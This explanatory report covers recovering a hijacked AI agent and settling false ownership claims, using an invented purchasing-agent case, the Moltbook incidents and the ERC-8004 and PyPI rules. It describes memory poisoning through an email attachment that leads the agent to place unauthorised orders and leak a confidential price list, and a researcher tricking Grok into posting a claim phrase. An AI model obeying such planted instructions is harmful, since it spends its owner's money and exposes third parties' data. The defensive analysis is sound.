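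At 09:00 on Thursday, Tomas notices two orders from a supplier he doesn't know. Without asking the agent about them, he opens the provider's control page on his phone, confirms his identity with a security key and stops the agent. The provider revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its connections. Tomas also freezes the card, because a shop that already has the card details can charge it without the agent's token. At 09:03, a third order appears, which the agent submitted just before he stopped it.

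By 10:00, Tomas has copied the logs, memory and settings. The list of scheduled tasks includes a weekly order, due at noon, that the agent set up on the new supplier's website. Stopping the agent hasn't cancelled the order, so he cancels it on the website.

At 11:00, he traces the false preference to Monday's attachment. The copies from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all contain it, so he picks the one from 02:00 on Monday and checks that it doesn't mention the supplier.

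At 13:00, he reinstalls the agent and restores Monday's copy. He adds back three genuine notes from the past few days but leaves out the agent's summaries of that week's conversations, which might repeat the false instruction.

At 14:00, he replaces every password and key the agent had stored. He also checks his email account for forwarding rules he didn't create. The agent gets a new token that only lets it read email.

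At 15:00, Tomas reviews everything the agent has done since Monday at 14:10. He cancels one order and arranges to return another. The third order timed out, so he asks the shop whether it went through before ordering the materials elsewhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeating a purchase after a timeout can buy the item twice. The agent had also emailed the new supplier a confidential price list from another company. Revoking access can't recall the list, so he tells that company what happened.

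At 17:00, the owner lets the agent draft replies, which he sends himself. The next day, it can write to existing contacts. After a week, it can place orders of up to 50 dollars if he approves them on his phone. After a month, he restores the old spending limit but still approves orders from new suppliers.

If Tomas had only changed his email password and told the agent to avoid the supplier, the noon order would have gone ahead and the false preference would have stayed in memory.

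### Why a wait needs a freeze first

A waiting period helps protect an account because the person claiming it does not control it yet. A hijacked agent, however, can keep acting throughout the wait. Suppose it does 100 dollars of harm an hour. If the provider leaves the agent running during a three-day wait, the harm reaches 7,200 dollars. If the provider stops the agent first, the owner loses only three days of its services, worth perhaps 60 dollars at the 20 dollars a day used for accounts.

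As with freezing an account, even a weak report can justify stopping the agent. The threshold here is a 0.8% chance that the agent has been hijacked, which is the hourly cost of stopping it divided by the hourly harm from a hijacking.

Once the agent has stopped, an owner who has already proved their identity gains little from a further wait and can start rebuilding it immediately. A wait makes more sense when someone other than the owner may be claiming the agent, because whoever rebuilds it gets its memory and permissions.

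A planted rule may act only when a particular invoice arrives, so a few quiet days don't prove that the repair worked. If that invoice arrives once every 30 days on average, at random times, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is 90% over three days and 63% over two weeks. Tomas's spending limit and approval step protect him even if he has missed a rule, whereas a trial period helps only if the rule acts during it.

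### When other people or agents depend on it

Stopping an agent costs more when others rely on it. If the agent also handles stock enquiries for a whole company, stopping it might cost 30 dollars an hour. If a hijacked agent still does 100 dollars of harm an hour, a full stop is worthwhile only when the chance of a hijacking is above 30%.

A partial stop can be a better first response. Suppose blocking payments and outside messages costs 3 dollars an hour and prevents 90 of the 100 dollars of harm. This is worthwhile if the probability of a hijacking is at least about 3%. Stopping the stock enquiries as well would cost another 27 dollars an hour and prevent at most 10 dollars of harm, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the hijacking were certain.

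That calculation changes if the agent can mislead other agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a shared memory store can link the behaviour of many agents. If others read the hijacked agent's notes, the owner also needs to cut off that store and may have to check every agent that has used it since the attack began.

Some revocation systems try to keep shared agents running. Under *VERA* (2026), an agent stays active after one person withdraws authorisation if someone else has independently authorised it. Zhu and Wang likewise preserve work that has separate, current authorisation. This approach suits a stolen permission or a departing employee but not a poisoned memory, because an agent that sales and purchasing both use would apply the same false rule to both departments' work.

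A company can limit the disruption of stopping an agent completely by keeping a simple replacement ready. For example, a second agent with its own credentials could answer stock enquiries but not spend money or change records. The replacement would have to start from a separate clean copy, because an agent that read the original's memory would pick up the same false rule.

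## False claims to own a deployed AI agent

Tomas could stop his purchasing agent because the provider already knew it was his. If someone else had also claimed the agent, the provider would first have had to decide which of them owned it.

### Evidence of ownership

In this invented example, Marta runs marketing for a small travel company and sets up an agent that answers customers' questions. She opens the platform account with her personal email address and links it to her own X account. The company pays the bills. Joel, a freelance developer, registered the agent's web address and runs the agent on his server, so he holds its signing key (the secret code that proves a message or payment came from the agent). After Marta leaves the company, she, Joel and the company each claim to own the agent.

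| Evidence | What it shows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform account | Who can change the agent's settings | Marta |
| Signing key | Who can act as the agent | Joel |
| Billing record | Who pays for it | The company |
| Domain | Who controls its web address | Joel |
| Linked X account | Who could post from that account when claiming the agent | Marta |
| Employment contract | Who is entitled to work Marta did in her job | The company |

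The company is probably the owner, although it controls only the payments. A platform would choose Marta if it trusted whoever could log in, or Joel if it trusted whoever held the signing key. The contract is the best evidence of who is entitled to the agent but the hardest for a platform to judge, because support staff can't easily tell whether it is genuine or whether it covers something Marta built partly at home.

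Having several kinds of evidence doesn't always make a claim stronger. If Marta also held the key and the domain, a thief with her unlocked laptop might be able to use every credential in the table.

### Stolen credentials and false claims

Someone who steals an agent's credentials can act as the agent, but the platform still has the right owner on record. The owner can cancel the credentials and clean up the agent. In a false ownership claim, an impostor persuades the platform to record him as the owner. Cancelling the old credentials then helps the impostor, because the platform will send him the new ones.

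Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch, had both problems within days of its launch on 28 January 2026.

### How people claimed agents on Moltbook

To join Moltbook, a person sent their agent a prompt, registered it and claimed its account through X, according to BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity*. The claim was a public post. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard message in which the person said they were claiming the named agent on Moltbook.

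The post linked the agent to an X account, but the account might reveal little about the person behind it. Luo and colleagues collected up to ten recent original posts from each owner. Of the 15,552 accounts with at least one post, 4,802 (31%) had only claim messages in the sample. Some people may have opened an account just to claim an agent, while others may have claimed so many agents that the messages filled the sample. Separately, 3,149 agents had posted on Moltbook without any linked X account.

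Asking a claimant questions about the owner would not have helped much, because an impostor could have learned the answers from the agent's public posts. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents they studied had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners in such posts, including details of their jobs, health and finances. They also found that agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users in what they wrote about and how they wrote. Such a resemblance could support a claim, but the finding is an average over thousands of agent-owner pairs, and an impostor could imitate the owner's style.

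### The false claim to Grok's account

Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly showed how to falsely claim an AI agent without stealing anything. According to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, he tricked Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to people on X, into posting Moltbook's code phrase, which let him verify an account he had named Grok-1.

This was an experiment, and O'Reilly didn't take an existing agent from anyone. But readers would have had good reason to think xAI was responsible for whatever Grok-1 posted. The code phrase proved only that someone could get Grok's X account to publish it. An ordinary owner whose agent can post to X is vulnerable in the same way, because a stranger could trick the agent into claiming another agent in the owner's name.

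### What the exposed database allowed

The larger problem at Moltbook was exposed credentials. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key within minutes in code that the website sent to every visitor. Such a key is safe to publish if the database limits what its users can see, but Moltbook hadn't set those limits. The researchers could read the secret API keys of about 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's API key could post and send messages as that agent.

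404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported the same flaw, which O'Reilly had found independently. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media confirmed that the keys were exposed and, with O'Reilly's permission, demonstrated the flaw on his account.

The database also held a claim token for each agent, which Wiz says was used to claim ownership. A stranger with an unclaimed agent's token might have been able to claim the agent before its owner did, though Wiz doesn't report testing this.

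Wiz also says that outsiders could change every table in the database. Its researchers tested this by editing a post. If the same access covered the table of owners, an intruder could have replaced an owner's details with his own, and Moltbook's records would then have supported his claim. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so changing one owner's record could have affected dozens of agents. After a breach like this, a platform should compare ownership claims with a copy of its records from before the exposure.

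### What changed at Moltbook

Moltbook took about three hours from Wiz's first contact to close the holes Wiz had found. It also took the site offline and reset every API key, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) says the shutdown lasted 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

The reset made the stolen keys useless, but new keys alone wouldn't correct a false link like the one between Grok and Grok-1. The reset also depended on owners noticing that their agents had stopped. Li estimated from the regularity of an agent's posts whether it ran without human prompting. Of the agents that at first seemed to, 75.4% disappeared during the 14-day study. Some owners had presumably lost interest, leaving behind agents that a stranger might later try to claim. OX Security's *TeamPCP Copycats* reported that users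 could create agent accounts but not delete them, so abandoned names would accumulate.

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook. Meta executive Vishal Shah praised the site's registry, in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. The Grok-1 experiment is a reason to doubt how securely the registry tied agents to their owners.

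Moltbook's new terms of service soon made users solely responsible for what their agents did. People still signed up through X, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*, which doesn't mention any procedure for choosing between two claimants. Sole responsibility makes a false link more harmful, because the wrong person could be blamed for a stranger's agent. It also gives real owners a reason to deny that a misbehaving agent is theirs, so a platform could face two people who each insist that the agent belongs to the other.

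### ERC-8004 and transferable agents

The company behind Moltbook kept the record of who owned each agent. *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, puts that record in a public register. Each agent has a unique digital token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent. The token links to a file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. A second register stores clients' ratings of the agent, from 0 to 100.

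CryptoSlate described the standard as a draft, but Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists working versions of both registers on Base, a network built on Ethereum.

An owner can sell the token or give it away, but the transfer doesn't move everything that makes up the agent.

| Part of the agent | After the token changes hands |
|---|---|
| Recorded owner | The new holder |
| Right to edit the agent's file | Passes to the new holder |
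| Identity number and past ratings | Stay with the token |
| Payment wallet | Cleared until the new owner verifies one |
| Server, domain and memory | Stay where they were unless the seller hands them over |

The rule on payment wallets, which comes from RNWY's guide to the standard, keeps clients from paying the previous owner by mistake. But the buyer also gets the ratings, and could run worse software under the same name. Clients should therefore check whether the ratings predate the last transfer.

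The ERC-8004 register accepts a transfer if it is signed with the owner's key. A thief who copies that key can move the token to his own address and become the recorded owner, whereas a stolen API key on Moltbook left the owner's name on the record. The thief can also verify a payment wallet, because that check shows only that he controls the wallet. Anyone can see that the token moved, but the register doesn't show whether the owner sold it or a thief took it.

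The thief might prefer to leave the token where it is. He could edit the agent's file to send clients to his own server while the register still names the real owner.

An early draft of ERC-8004 includes no waiting period for transfers and no way to reverse them, but owners can add some protection themselves. Alchemy, which makes tools for blockchain developers, points out that the key that owns the token can be different from the one the agent uses every day. Someone who breaks into the agent's server would then get only the everyday key. An owner could also keep the token in a wallet that delays transfers, like a Bitcoin vault, though this would also slow honest sales.

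The recorded owner of an agent may not control it. Under a related Ethereum proposal, an agent's token can be tied to a second token, such as one representing a character in a collection. Whoever buys the second token gains control of the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record doesn't change.

### How the Python Package Index handles abandoned names

The Python Package Index (PyPI) distributes free software for the Python programming language. Each project has a unique name, and people who trust the name may install whatever its holder publishes next. Giving a name to an impostor could therefore harm many users.

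*PEP 541* (Langa, 2017) proposed written rules for these disputes, partly because decisions made without them could look arbitrary. PyPI's current policy, *Name Retention*, keeps the same conditions. Maintainers try to reach the current holder at least three times, using the email addresses in the holder's profile, the project's listing and its documentation, and stop after six weeks. A project counts as abandoned only if maintainers can't reach the holder, there has been no release for twelve months, and the holder has not been active on the project's home page.

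Even then, someone who wants to continue an unresponsive holder's project must show that they tried to contact the holder, that they have already improved their own copy, and that publishing it under another name wouldn't be an acceptable solution. The maintainers can still refuse if they have other concerns.

PyPI says it will never reassign a name against the wishes of a holder it can reach, and its maintainers don't settle disputes over active projects. If two people who run a project together fall out, they have to resolve the dispute themselves. But the Python Software Foundation can transfer a name after an intellectual property complaint, and a working group has the final say even when a case doesn't meet every condition.

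The drawback is the delay. In the forum thread *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?*, someone had waited five weeks for a reply to their request for an apparently abandoned name, and knew of a backlog of similar requests. The name was the last thing holding up their project's launch. Still, most people who want an unused name lose less by waiting than an owner locked out of an email account does. If the wait costs the claimant only a dollar a day and the holder's noticing rate is 0.1, the earlier cost model gives a best wait of about 40 days, close to PyPI's six weeks.

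PyPI's test for abandonment would need some changes to work for agents. A software project with no maintainer stops producing releases, but an agent can keep posting every few hours long after its owner has forgotten it or died, so the platform would need to look for activity by a person. An agent may also hold its owner's private messages and passwords, which a new owner of the name has no right to see.

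### What a claims procedure would need

The following procedure is an inference from these cases and doesn't describe any particular platform's rules.

1. The claimant says whether they want to regain their own agent, remove a false link to their name or take over an abandoned one. Removing a false link should require less evidence than gaining control.
2. The platform blocks payments, transfers and changes of ownership while it investigates. It saves the current ownership records and compares them with older copies.
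3. Staff contact everyone the evidence connects to the agent, using details that predate the dispute. Each person confirms their answer in a way the agent can't imitate, such as by touching a security key.
4. The platform waits. Six weeks is reasonable for an agent that seems abandoned, but too long for a business that depends on one every day. Activity by the agent doesn't count as an objection.
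5. A person who can read contracts and invoices makes the decision and explains it in writing. The losing side can appeal before the handover.
6. The new owner of an abandoned agent gets its name but not its memory or credentials. The platform shows the date of the change next to any older ratings.

A deposit could discourage repeated false claims, but the platform would have to waive it for people who can't afford one.

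In Marta's case, the platform would block the agent's payments and contact Marta, Joel and the company. Suppose Joel confirms that he was only a contractor, while Marta objects to the company's claim. Since both remaining claimants are reachable, waiting longer would not help the platform determine who owns the agent. If the contract clearly covers the agent, the reviewer can give it to the company along with its customer records, return Marta's personal notes to her and unlink her X account.

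If the contract is unclear, the platform shouldn't guess who owns the agent. It could keep the agent frozen and let Marta and the company each start a new one under a different name until they agree or a court decides. The company's customers would still need answers about their holidays, so the company should be able to copy its booking records to its new agent immediately.
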